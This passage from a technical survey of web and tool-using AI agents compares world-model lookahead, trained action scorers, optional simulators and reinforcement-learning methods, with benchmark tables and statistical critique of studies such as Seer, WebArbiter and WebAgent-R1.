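The researchers then tested world models on held-out pairs. The same judge chose between two pages each time, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The results by site imply that there were 875 pairs.

| World model | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Trained with the matching reward | 80.8% |
| Dreamer-7B | 74.5% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without further training | 62.9% |
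| GPT-4o without further training | 49.4% |
| Trained on the same data to write the full page | 47.8% |

The first and last models both started from Qwen3-8B and learned from the same data, so the 33-point gap comes from how they were trained. Training Qwen3-8B to write the full page made it worse at this test than it was before training.

However, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the matching reward, because the models' output also differed. One produced short descriptions and the other whole pages. Chae and colleagues had already found that a world model trained on short descriptions of changes helped their agent more than one trained on full pages. A model trained on the new data to copy such descriptions would have been a closer comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

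The lead over Dreamer-7B is 6.3 points, with an interval of about 2 to 10, but it depends partly on the judge. It shrinks to 3.2 points when the judge is Llama-3.1-70B, which was not used in training. The new model also had the advantage of being trained on the WebArena sites used in the test.

GPT-4o scored no better than guessing on this test, yet it was the most useful of the world models that Gu and colleagues tried in WebDreamer. A poor score here therefore doesn't mean that a model's predictions are useless in a complete agent.

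### Do better descriptions lead to better choices?

A more relevant test is whether a scorer picks better actions when given the descriptions. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this, WebPRMBench. It contains 1,150 decisions from four sets of web tasks, and each decision has one correct action and four wrong ones. The stricter of its two measures counts a decision as right only if the scorer prefers the correct action to all four others. Since the correct action is always on the list, this measures $q$ almost directly.

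The paper that introduced the matching reward tested three versions of Qwen2.5 as scorers, with and without predicted results. The figures are averages over the four sets.

| Scorer | Actions only | With WebWorld-8B's predictions | With the matching model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 26.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 42.8% | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to choose actions | 55.8% | 67.6% | 72.7% |

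Predictions helped every scorer, including on sites that the matching model hadn't trained on. For the 7B model, using the new predictions added 12 points, training the scorer added 13, and doing both added 30.

But a better-trained scorer can do just as well without predictions. WebArbiter, which Zhang and colleagues built from the same 7B model, first writes down what would count as progress on the task and then compares the actions. It reached 74.6 percent from the actions alone. Nobody has reported how WebArbiter performs with predictions, so it's unclear whether predictions add something new or only make up for a scorer that doesn't reason enough.

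### Comparing candidates and predicting their results

The most direct evidence on web tasks comes from *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*. The paper reports results on WebArena-Lite for three versions of an agent, all running in the same software, with GPT-4o as both the policy and the scorer.

| Agent | Success rate | Tasks solved out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 13.9% | 23 |
| Reranking of five candidates | 21.8% | 36 |
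| Reranking with predicted results | 28.5% | 47 |

Comparing candidates added 13 tasks, and predicting their results added another 11, so slightly more than half of the total gain came without any simulation. The total gain of 14.5 points is well outside sampling error, with an interval from about 6 to 23. The intervals for the two separate gains both include zero, running from −0.3 to 16.1 points for comparing candidates and from −2.7 to 16.0 for predicting their results.

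WebDreamer's shopping test and the WMA agent's 200-task test also compared reranking with prediction. Across all three experiments, agents solved 98 of 479 tasks with reranking and 125 with prediction, a gain of 5.6 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 11.0). The pooled figure is rough because the experiments used different world models and tasks, but it is the first result in this web evidence that suggests prediction adds something beyond reranking and that chance doesn't easily explain.

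All three experiments used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini as the policy, so the gain may be smaller with today's stronger models.

The reactive agent's 13.9 percent is also very low. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o reactively on the same benchmark and it solved 31.5 percent, more than the other GPT-4o agent did with candidates, predictions and reranking combined. The surrounding software, including the prompts and how it presents pages, can evidently matter more than lookahead. Lookahead may have fixed some mistakes in the weaker agent that a better reactive agent doesn't make.

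### Scorer quality and self-evaluation

Kim and colleagues kept the policy fixed and changed the scorer. They trained their own scorer, Web-Shepherd, on about 40,000 comparisons between actions, built from tasks that people had completed. Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals, such as opening the right category and finding the cheapest disk. It then scores each candidate action without simulating any pages. For each subgoal, it estimates the probability that the subgoal is finished, adds half the probability that it is in progress, and averages the results over the checklist.

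At each step, the policy proposed five actions and the agent executed the highest-scoring one. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used the same policies with WebArbiter.

| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (reactive) | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | 34.5% | 39.4% |
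| WebArbiter (7B) | 40.5% | 47.0% |

When GPT-4o-mini scored its own proposals without a checklist, it solved 13 fewer tasks than when it acted directly. With a checklist, it solved about as many tasks as when it acted directly. The same scorer made the stronger GPT-4o policy worse, as we would expect from the threshold $p/c$. The drops are within sampling error, but the contrast with the trained scorers is large. Web-Shepherd raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate by 10.9 points, with an interval from about 1 to 21.

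WebArbiter's lead is a little less certain than it looks, because its results by site imply that it attempted 155 tasks, ten fewer than the reactive agents in the table. If it had attempted those ten and failed them all, its success rate with GPT-4o would still be the highest, at about 44 percent.

Self-evaluation doesn't always fail. In the experiment with the matching reward, GPT-4o scored its own proposals, and reranking them seemed to help. But the baseline there, a reactive agent that solved only 13.9 percent of tasks, was much easier to beat.

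Simulation might fix one weakness of trained reranking, which is misjudging what an action would do. This was one of Web-Shepherd's most common errors. In one example, it gave a low score to scrolling down, even though the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed.

### Seer trains the predictor and the scorer

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Seer*, trained both parts and left the policy unchanged. Their agents answer difficult questions by researching them on the web with two tools. One returns search results, and the other reads a page and extracts whatever is relevant to a stated goal.

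The researchers first ran several language models on training questions, sometimes restarting a run from the middle to see how else it could continue. They used these runs to train two models, each based on Qwen3.5-9B. One, the simulator, was trained on 0.7 million pairs of tool calls and real responses. Given only the call, such as a search query, it predicts what the tool will return.

The scorer learned from a million partial histories, labelled by whether the run ended in a correct answer. A history $n$ steps before the end has the target

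$$G = 0.95^{\,n} R$$

where $R$ is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Four steps before a correct answer, the target is 0.81. In a run that ended with a wrong answer, it is 0 at every step. The scorer therefore prefers histories that seem both likely to succeed and close to finishing.

The policy proposes several calls, the simulator predicts a response to each, and the scorer rates the imagined histories. A version of Monte Carlo tree search then selects a call. The method allows deeper trees, but every experiment used a depth of 1, where the search, with enough visits, does little more than pick the call with the highest score. The agent executes the selected call, keeps the real response and discards the imagined ones.

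With 32 candidates per step, Seer raised accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, from 13.6 to 41.7 percent for Qwen3.5-4B and from 22.3 to 50.5 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. The percentages imply a test set of only 103 questions, but gains of 28 points are far too large to be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also tried RAP@4, in which the agent's own model predicts the responses and scores them. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0 percent for the 4B model and from 14.2 to 13.9 percent for the 9B model. Seer with just four candidates reached 18.8 and 25.2 percent on the same models.

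Larger agents gained less. The figures are averages over the same five benchmarks. The second column shows agents that made four complete attempts and chose the most common answer.

| Agent's model | Alone | Four attempts | Seer, 4 candidates | Seer, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.3% | 15.9% | 18.8% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.2% | 22.8% | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% | 52.7% |
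| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.0% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 58.2% |

A simulator and scorer built from a 9B model helped even a 397B agent, possibly because they had learned from real tool responses and final results, which the larger model did not have when it chose its next search.

### Which part of Seer produces the gain?

Zhou and colleagues tested different combinations on GAIA with four candidates per step. The last column averages over all eight models they tried.

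| Version | 4B | 9B | 397B | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 13.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% | 41.9% |
| Trained scorer, actions only | 23.3% | 31.1% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| Trained scorer, simulated responses | 29.1% | 35.9% | 76.7% | 50.6% |
| Trained scorer, real responses | 38.8% | 45.6% | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| Agent's own scoring, real responses | 16.5% | 44.7% | 73.8% | 48.7% |

Using the trained scorer to compare bare actions added about 6 points on average, and simulation added nearly 3 more. Simulation beat bare actions for seven of the eight models and tied for the other, so the effect is small but fairly consistent. These results may overstate the benefit of simulation, because the scorer was trained on histories that included tool responses. A scorer trained to judge bare actions, like Web-Shepherd, might have done better without predictions.

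The last row helps explain why RAP@4 failed. The 4B model judged even real responses badly, reaching 16.5 percent compared with 38.8 percent for the trained scorer. The 9B model judged real responses almost as well as the trained scorer, so its failure in RAP@4 probably came from poor predictions, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

More candidates usually helped the small agents. On GAIA, increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 32 raised the 4B model's score from 29.1 to 41.7 percent and the 9B model's from 35.9 to 50.5 percent. But Qwen3.5-35B peaked at 64.1 percent with 8 candidates and fell to 57.3 percent with 32, the same as it scored alone. Across all eight models and five benchmarks, some smaller number of candidates beat 32 in 14 of 40 cases. Extra candidates would produce this pattern if they raise $c$ but also give scoring errors more chances to lower $q$.

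A check on the scorer supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the correct answers and asked it to choose among the same candidate searches as Seer's scorer. With the 397B agent on GAIA, the two made the same choice 25 percent of the time when there were four candidates, the rate expected by chance, and 10 percent of the time when there were 32. Several searches can be equally good, so a disagreement isn't always a mistake, but the scorer clearly has room to improve.

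The researchers did not test different lookahead depths. They kept the depth at 1 partly because the scorer had been trained only on real histories and could score simulated ones inaccurately.

Seer made about as many real tool calls as the agent alone, but it needed much more local computation. With 32 candidates, each step requires 32 proposals, about 32 simulated responses and 32 scores, which adds up to nearly a hundred model runs instead of one. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure running time, memory or energy on any device. The 4B agent also needs a separate 9B model, so the full system is larger than the agent's name suggests.

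### From tool calls to clicks

Seer's actions are much easier to simulate than most browser actions because a search query or a page address contains most of the information the simulator needs. An action such as "click [1582]" can't be interpreted without the page, and its effect may also depend on things the page doesn't show, such as whether the user is logged in. The interface simulators that *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) lists, including ViMo and Code2World, all take both the current screen and the action as input. Seer's simulator would need at least those two inputs to work on a shopping site.

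The simulator may also rely more on memorized web content than on an understanding of how sites behave. In one of the paper's examples, it received only the address of a scientific article and a request for a grant number, yet it produced the exact number. Such recall could help an agent decide which article to open, but it wouldn't help predict today's disk prices or the contents of a user's cart.

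Reading and searching are also harmless. If Seer chooses a bad query, it wastes one call and can try another, but a web agent that clicks the wrong button may place an order. Seer's results are therefore most relevant to the parts of web tasks that involve finding information. They provide little evidence about forms, carts and purchases, where simulating an action before taking it would be most valuable.

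### A frozen policy with trained guidance

Zhou and colleagues describe Seer as an inference-time method, and the policy's weights stay fixed. However, its scorer was trained on whether the final result was correct, the same signal that reinforcement learning would use to train the policy. Agents guided by trained parts, such as Seer, fall between policy training and pure inference-time search, which uses only an unchanged model.

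This middle position lets developers train the simulator and scorer once and reuse them with many policies, as Seer did with models from two families. Developers can also add both components to a policy whose weights they can't change. But like any lookahead that only selects, it adds computation at every step and can choose only from the policy's own proposals.

Training can give the policy some of the benefit of lookahead. Gao and colleagues trained the policy for one round on the choices that their trained world model and scorer made in 500 new ALFWorld games. Without lookahead, the policy then won 65.3 percent of the test games, up from 57.1 percent and close to the 66.4 percent that the original policy won with lookahead at every step. Training on the most common of the four proposals instead made no difference, so the improvement came from the comparisons and not simply from additional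 training.

If a frozen agent does better with trained guidance than alone, that doesn't show that inference-time computation is better than training. A fair test would compare the guided agent with a policy trained on the same data, and would count the size of all the models involved. For the 4B agent in Seer, the natural comparison is a 9B policy trained on the same million histories, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

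## Experiments that give the agent an exact or optional simulator

In most of the lookahead systems described so far, the software controls when to simulate. WebDreamer, for example, predicts the result of every remaining candidate at every step, even when the right click is obvious. The alternative is to offer the simulator as a tool and let the agent decide when to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an exact simulator, so wrong predictions could not explain a failure.

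### Four tasks and three conditions

The researchers tested nine vision-language models (language models that also take images) on four interactive tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a gift, and falling into a hole ends the game. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto marked squares. In Navigation, it has to find something in a simulated 3D home using a first-person view, and in PrimitiveSkill, it moves blocks with a simulated robot arm.

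On each turn, the agent could either act or simulate, with up to three moves at a time. If it simulated, the software copied the environment, carried out the moves only in the copy, and returned up to three images of what happened. An attempt ended when the agent reached the goal or had used 15 turns.

In the first condition, the simulator was hidden, so the agent could only act. In the second, the instructions described the simulator and left its use optional. In the third, the instructions required the agent to simulate its moves before every real action. The last column of the table shows how many attempts included at least one simulation when simulation was optional.

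| Model | Hidden | Optional | Forced | Attempts with a simulation (optional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
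| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

With optional access to the simulator, six of the nine models did worse, and only the two GPT-5 models did better, by a point or two. The usage rates imply 684 attempts per model in each condition. Llama-4-Maverick's 8-point drop is larger than sampling error would explain, with an interval from about −13 to −3 points, but GPT-4o's 4-point drop could be chance.

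According to the paper's abstract, some agents simulated less than 1 percent of the time. That figure comes from a separate test on questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator that GPT-5 never used.

### Where GPT-5 gained

GPT-5's average gain was small, but its success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent on FrozenLake and from 6 to 14 percent on Sokoban. It fell from 74 to 71 percent on Navigation.

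This pattern makes sense, and low simulator use isn't always a mistake. A fall through the ice is final, and a badly pushed box may be stuck for good, so previewing a move can prevent a loss. In Navigation, a wrong turn is easy to reverse, and a simulation uses a turn just as a real move does, so an agent may do better to walk into the next room and look.

But each task has only 64 games, which weakens the evidence for these gains. On FrozenLake, GPT-5 won 12 games only when the simulator was available and 4 only when it was not. The result therefore differed in 16 games, but GPT-5 used the simulator in only 13, so at least three of the differences had some other cause.

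On Navigation, offering Qwen2.5-VL-72B the simulator changed the result of 93 of the 300 attempts, about half for the better and half for the worse, but the model simulated in only one of them. Qian and colleagues' counts of cases in which the simulator "helps" or "hurts" therefore include many in which the agent never used it. The longer instructions may have changed the model's behaviour, or its answers may vary between runs. Qian and colleagues ran each attempt once, so we can't separate the two.

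### Forced simulation and the turn limit

Forcing the agents to simulate made every model worse on average, and Qian and colleagues conclude that forced simulation amplifies the agents' existing weaknesses. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is the turn limit. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in attempts that lasted 14.4 turns, which left about two turns for acting, hardly enough to solve much.

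GPT-4o averaged 8.3 turns with the simulator hidden and 11.7 when forced to use it, while GPT-5's average rose from 7.7 to 11.3. The researchers nevertheless report no meaningful difference in the number of turns between conditions.

But the limit probably doesn't explain all of the harm. On FrozenLake, where games are short, seven of the nine models still did worse under forced use. GPT-5-mini's win rate fell from 86 to 67 percent, although its games lasted only 7.4 turns on average. The two exceptions were GPT-4o, which won 58 percent in all three conditions, and GPT-5, which needed only 5.6 turns per game and won 91 percent, its best result in any condition. On Navigation, where GPT-5 used 6.7 of its 10.8 turns to simulate, its success rate fell from 74 to 58 percent. Repeating the experiment without counting simulations as turns would show how much of the harm comes from simulation itself.

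The instructions may also have discouraged agents from using the simulator well, because they described its output as "predictive, not authoritative" although it was exact in these four tasks. An agent that doubted a safe route it had seen in the simulation was therefore following its instructions.

### More simulations and more failures

Attempts with more simulations failed more often. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents keep simulating because they are confused, and that they don't turn the results into a plan. This may be right, but the correlation doesn't show that simulating causes failure.

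An agent has more reason to simulate in a hard game and is also more likely to fail. A successful attempt stops early, which leaves fewer turns in which to simulate, while a failing one can run to the limit. The analysis also pools models that simulate at very different rates. Llama-4-Maverick simulated 4.8 times per attempt and GPT-5 only 0.4 times, so part of the link between simulation and failure may just reflect GPT-5 being the better model. Because every simulation uses up a turn, extra calls can also cause failures that they wouldn't cause in a system without that rule.

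### What to simulate, how to read it, and when to act

Qian and colleagues examined 60 cases by hand and listed the reasons why the simulator helped or hurt. GPT-4o then labelled the remaining cases, and its main label matched the human one in 49 of the original 60. The labels are based on the assumption that the simulator caused the difference between two attempts, so they are better for describing recurring mistakes than for measuring how much they hurt performance. The researchers group the failures around three decisions.

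The agent first has to decide what to simulate. In an example from the robot-arm instructions, the agent knows the positions of two cubes but not which one is red, so it simulates picking up the first to find out. But the agents often tested only the action they already favoured. In FrozenLake, that would mean simulating one route to the gift without comparing it with another.

The agent then has to interpret the result, which went wrong most clearly on the image questions. If an agent asks for a video of a chair moving "slightly" without specifying the camera position, the generated scene may fit several answers. The agent can then take it as support for the answer it already favored.

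Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop simulating and act. An agent might find in simulation that moving down and then right reaches the gift, but simulate the same moves again instead of making them. Such loops and over-planning were common failures in the interactive tasks.

### How far this applies to web agents

None of the four tasks involves a website. FrozenLake and Sokoban show the whole board, so a capable model can often work out the result of a move without help. A shop's home page doesn't show what lies behind its links, so a simulator could add more information there, but an actual world model would have to guess the hidden content.

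The more important difference is that in WebDreamer and the WMA agent, the software runs the whole loop of proposing, predicting, scoring and selecting, so the agent can't forget to simulate or get stuck simulating the same click. The software makes two of the three decisions, and the agent only has to judge the predictions, which is part of $q$, the selector's chance of picking a right candidate. Even forced simulation differed from this, because the agent had to preview its intended moves but did not have to compare them with anything.

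GPT-4o can use exact predictions when the software sets up the comparison. In the WMA researchers' test, seeing the true next pages raised its accuracy in choosing the correct action from 53 to 73 percent. Qian and colleagues' results therefore don't contradict the gains from fixed lookahead, and they apply more directly to a general browser agent that has a simulator among its tools. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reads them as a warning that giving agents a simulator is not enough.

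### Always, never or sometimes

An agent in a fixed loop can't misjudge when to simulate, but it has to run a simulation at every step. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent should plan that often. Their agent writes its plans as text, such as "collect wood, then build a table", and uses no simulator, but it faces a similar choice between thinking ahead and acting.

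They describe the benefit of a new plan as the expected improvement over keeping the old one:

$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V(c, p_{\text{new}}) - V(c, p_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here $c$ is everything the agent has seen so far, $p$ is a plan, and $V$ is the reward the agent can expect if it follows that plan. Planning is worthwhile only if this benefit outweighs the drawbacks, which include computation, delay, and instability, because an agent that keeps changing plans may never finish one.

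The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B, without extra training, in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a maze-like search task. The agent planned at every step, every few steps, or never, with 100 games for each setting. An intermediate frequency worked best in both environments. In the search task, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path most often, which fits the idea that constant replanning makes behaviour unstable. Instructions such as "plan only when necessary" did not solve the problem, because the models mostly planned at every step or not at all.

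In *When and How Much to Imagine*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off with an actual simulator. Their models answered questions about a photographed scene, and a world model could generate views from other positions. On the SAT-Real benchmark, accuracy was 62.0 percent without generated views and 66.6 percent when the system always used them. Using them only where they led to a correct answer would have raised accuracy to 75.3 percent.

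These figures imply that the generated views corrected about 13 percent of the answers and changed about 9 percent from right to wrong. New mistakes canceled most of the benefit of always simulating, which also took about 30 times as long. The 75.3 percent is an upper bound, because reaching it requires knowing in advance which simulations will help.

### Training the agent to choose

Training might teach an agent when to plan if instructions don't. Paglieri and colleagues first had the 70B model play 1,024 Crafter games, planning every 2 to 12 steps. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate these games, including the plans, and then used reinforcement learning with a small penalty for each token of a plan.

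The trained 8B agent earned a reward of 0.387, against 0.379 for the untrained 70B model, and produced 85 percent fewer tokens. That comparison is weak evidence about planning, because only the small model had practised the game. As better evidence, the planning agent clearly beat an 8B agent that went through the same two training stages without plans. Imitation was essential, because with reinforcement learning alone, the agent that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't. Larger penalties made the trained agent plan less without hurting its play much, perhaps because it had begun to do some of the planning without writing it down.

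Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to decide whether to generate new views and which camera movements to try. A separate, frozen model answered the questions. For valid output, the reward was

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.1\,n - 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong without simulating}]$$

where $n$ is the number of simulated movements. Suppose the system has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly without simulation. A three-movement simulation then pays off only if it raises that chance above 70 percent. At 90 percent, no such simulation can pay off. The last term stops the model from learning to skip every simulation just to avoid the cost.

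| How the system decided | Accuracy | World-model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never simulate | 59.3% | 0 |
| Always simulate | 66.7% | 12.3 |
| Untrained 7B model decides | 61.3% | 1.8 |
| Trained 7B model decides | 69.3% | 3.0 |
| Untrained 14B model decides | 68.0% | 0.6 |

The trained model answered four more of the 150 questions correctly than constant simulation did. That lead could easily be chance with so few questions, but the trained model made only a quarter as many calls. The untrained 14B model did almost as well with even fewer calls, so special training may not always be necessary.

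An agent with an optional simulator has to judge whether to trust a prediction as well as when to request one. In *World Models Meet Language Models*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash often left an optional video generator unused, and that forcing it to watch generated videos didn't reliably improve its answers. They trained a model to decide whether to request a video, whether to accept it, and how far to rely on it. During training, an evaluator that could see the real outcome penalized the model for accepting a misleading video or rejecting a good one. Accuracy rose by 10.5 points over the baseline on puzzle questions and by 10.8 points on questions about real scenes. The training also rewarded correct answers, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning about the questions themselves.

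### Phone apps and a simulated shop

*WM-R1* (Han and Qian, 2026) comes closer to web browsing. It trains phone agents that can call a world model while reasoning. In one example, the agent considers tapping a search bar, but the simulated screen shows that the tap would land on an empty area. The agent moves the planned tap to the left and sees the cursor appear in a second simulation before acting.

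The world model also replaced the real phone during training. Simulation calls fell from about 4.2 to 1.8 per attempt as training progressed, while the average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.52. Han and Qian interpret this as the agent learning to save simulation for uncertain steps. However, the reward favoured successful attempts that used fewer calls, so the fall alone doesn't show that the agent learned which steps needed them.

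On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps, the untrained 7B model solved 22.4 percent of tasks alone and 28.7 percent with a fixed loop that proposed, simulated and selected actions. The trained agent solved 39.8 percent. Its 11-point lead over the fixed loop comes from both better choices about simulation and a better policy. A fairer test would run the fixed loop on the trained policy or remove the simulator from the trained agent at inference time, but Han and Qian report neither.

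WebWorld uses a simpler rule and searches only when the policy is uncertain. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent to choose how many steps to simulate, including none. They first labelled each step of recorded expert runs with the lookahead depth that scored best, where the score was how likely that depth made the expert's action, minus a small penalty for each extra simulated step. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust both the choice of depth and the policy. In the household game ALFWorld, fixed lookahead worked best at a depth of 3 and got worse beyond that, as the predictions became less accurate. The adaptive agent did better than any fixed depth, with less computation. It also beat agents that chose their depth at random, which is good evidence that it had learned something about when to look further ahead.

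The tests included WebShop, a simulated online shop. With Qwen3-8B, a reactive agent completed 18.6 percent of tasks, and an untrained version that chose its own lookahead depth completed 25.3 percent. Imitation training without lookahead reached 52.3 percent, and the full method reached 68.1 percent. Across three base models, the full method beat the best other trained agent by 1.4 to 7.0 points.

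The ALFWorld results suggest that much of this improvement comes from reinforcement learning. The agent won 88.6 percent of games with the reinforcement learning stage and 71.4 percent without it, and ordinary imitation training reached almost the same level, at 70.7 percent. Reinforcement learning improved the policy's actions as well as its choice of depth, so an agent with the same reinforcement learning but no lookahead might have made much of the same gain. The main comparisons don't include such an agent.

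## Studies that train the policy instead

Much of the gain in Imagine-then-Plan seems to come from reinforcement learning, which developers can also use without lookahead. Most trained web agents first imitate successful runs and then learn from their own attempts.

### Learning from recorded runs

For imitation, *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective as distillation, except that the action to copy comes from a recorded run instead of from search. The loss on each step is $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $a_t$ is the recorded action and $h_t$ is the history up to that step. If the recorded run clicks "Electronics" and the policy gives that click a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.4 lowers the loss to 0.92.

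Training on demonstrations gives the policy feedback on every step, but only on pages the demonstrator visited. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* that one wrong click can take the agent to a page unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

Imitation alone can still produce a strong agent. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on runs by an agent that used GPT-5.4. They kept only runs that passed automatic checks for correctness, efficiency and behaviour at steps that need the user's permission. The models solved 57.3, 63.4 and 72.3 percent of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. The GPT-5.4 agent solved 83.4 percent, which the researchers treat as an approximate upper bound on the score a model can reach by imitating it.

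### From the final reward back to the first click

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own attempts at tasks, without recorded actions to copy. In the simplest form, developers discard the failed attempts and make the actions in the successful ones more probable. *WebGym* (2026) reports that this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on WebGym's own test tasks from 26.2 to 42.9 percent.

WebAgent-R1 learns from failures too, using a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. Its advantage is

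$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Say the policy tries to buy the disk eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update raises the probability of every action in the two successful attempts and lowers that of every action in the six failures, within a limit on how far one update can move the policy. The policy then makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

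The first click therefore gets the same advantage as the last one, which is a crude way to assign credit. If a successful attempt began with a detour through "Office Products", the detour gets 1.73 as well. Detours should turn up more often in failures, so training makes them rarer on average, but this takes many attempts. For *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected about 54,000 attempts to train one small agent.

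Sparse rewards are a problem because if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. If a policy succeeded 1 percent of the time on every task, only 8 percent of groups would contain a success. At a success rate of 8.5 percent, about half would, and at 20.6 percent, 84 percent would. Llama-3.1-8B had the last two success rates before and after imitation in the WebAgent-R1 experiments, so even a modest imitation stage can make many more attempts useful.

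### WebRL and WebAgent-R1 on WebArena-Lite

WebRL, an earlier system, deals with sparse rewards by building a curriculum of new tasks from the agent's earlier attempts, as *WEBSERV* (2025) describes it. According to Wei and colleagues, WebRL uses GPT-4 to generate the new data and a separately trained model to judge success. It also reuses old attempts. WebAgent-R1 is simpler. It learns only from fresh attempts at existing tasks and gets its reward from the benchmark's own checking functions.

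Wei and colleagues used 9,460 recorded runs for imitation and 647 tasks for reinforcement learning. They tested on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite.

| Base model | Untrained | After imitation | WebRL | WebAgent-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | – | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 42.4% | 44.8% |

For the 8B model, WebAgent-R1 scored 24.2 points higher than imitation (interval about 14 to 34 points), so the benefit of reinforcement learning is clear. Its lead over WebRL is only four tasks, but it matched WebRL without generating tasks or training a judge. The choice of method still matters, because an agent that imitated only successful attempts reached 23.0 percent from the same base model, and another reinforcement learning method, DigiRL, reached 30.3 percent.

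Wei and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without the imitation stage and concluded that it was crucial to imitate first. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the same comparison includes GPT-4o at 13.9 percent and OpenAI's o3 at 39.4 percent.

Reinforcement learning did not raise success rates on every site. The 8B model's success rate on map tasks fell from 33.3 percent after imitation learning to 23.1 percent after reinforcement learning. These rates are consistent with 10 of 30 tasks and 6 of 26, so the two agents may not have attempted the same tasks. The 3B model's success rate on forum tasks fell from 42.1 to 26.3 percent, a difference of three tasks. Neither drop is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the models worse at these tasks.

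The training itself may have been flawed because several attempts shared one web server. *WEBSERV* warns that such attempts can interfere with each other. If one attempt deletes a review that another needs to find, the second may fail even though its actions were correct, and the update will still make those actions less probable.

### The strongest open agents of 2026

Newer agents train on many more sites and take screenshots as input. The table gives success rates on Online-Mind2Web for agents with published weights or a published training method.

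| Agent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebRL-4B | 32.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| OpenWebRL-8B | 38.7% | 54.0% | 67.0% |
| RMSWeb-8B | 36.6% | 59.4% | 66.4% |
| RMSWeb-32B | 53.7% | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| Fara-1.5-9B | – | 63.4% | – |
| Fara-1.5-27B | – | 72.3% | – |

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between agents, because the research groups used different judges and browser services. Bot detection alone could account for large differences. It stopped about 38 percent of Online-Mind2Web tasks in the *WebHarbor* (2026) experiments.

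OpenWebRL first trains a 4B model to imitate 412 runs recorded by a far larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. The 4B model then learns from its own attempts at about 2,200 tasks on live websites, with GPT-4.1 judging each attempt. It outperformed Qwen3-VL-235B on all three benchmarks, by only 3.3 points on Online-Mind2Web but by 7.7 points on WebVoyager, with an interval of about 2 to 13. A policy that learns from its own attempts can therefore do better than the agent it first imitated, even after imitating only a few hundred runs.

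Training also made the agent faster. Over 80 rounds, the average attempt fell from 14.0 to 8.9 steps. The reasoning at each step grew longer, but the total text per attempt dropped from about 10,900 to 7,900 tokens.

Yang and colleagues varied the imitation stage. Without it, the agent stayed about 10 points behind throughout reinforcement learning. Its success on hard tasks rose by only 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 points when it had imitated first, as one would expect if most groups of attempts at hard tasks contain no success. An agent that first imitated 1,900 runs improved less and finished below one that imitated 412, but the larger set was also less carefully selected, so its size may not be the cause.

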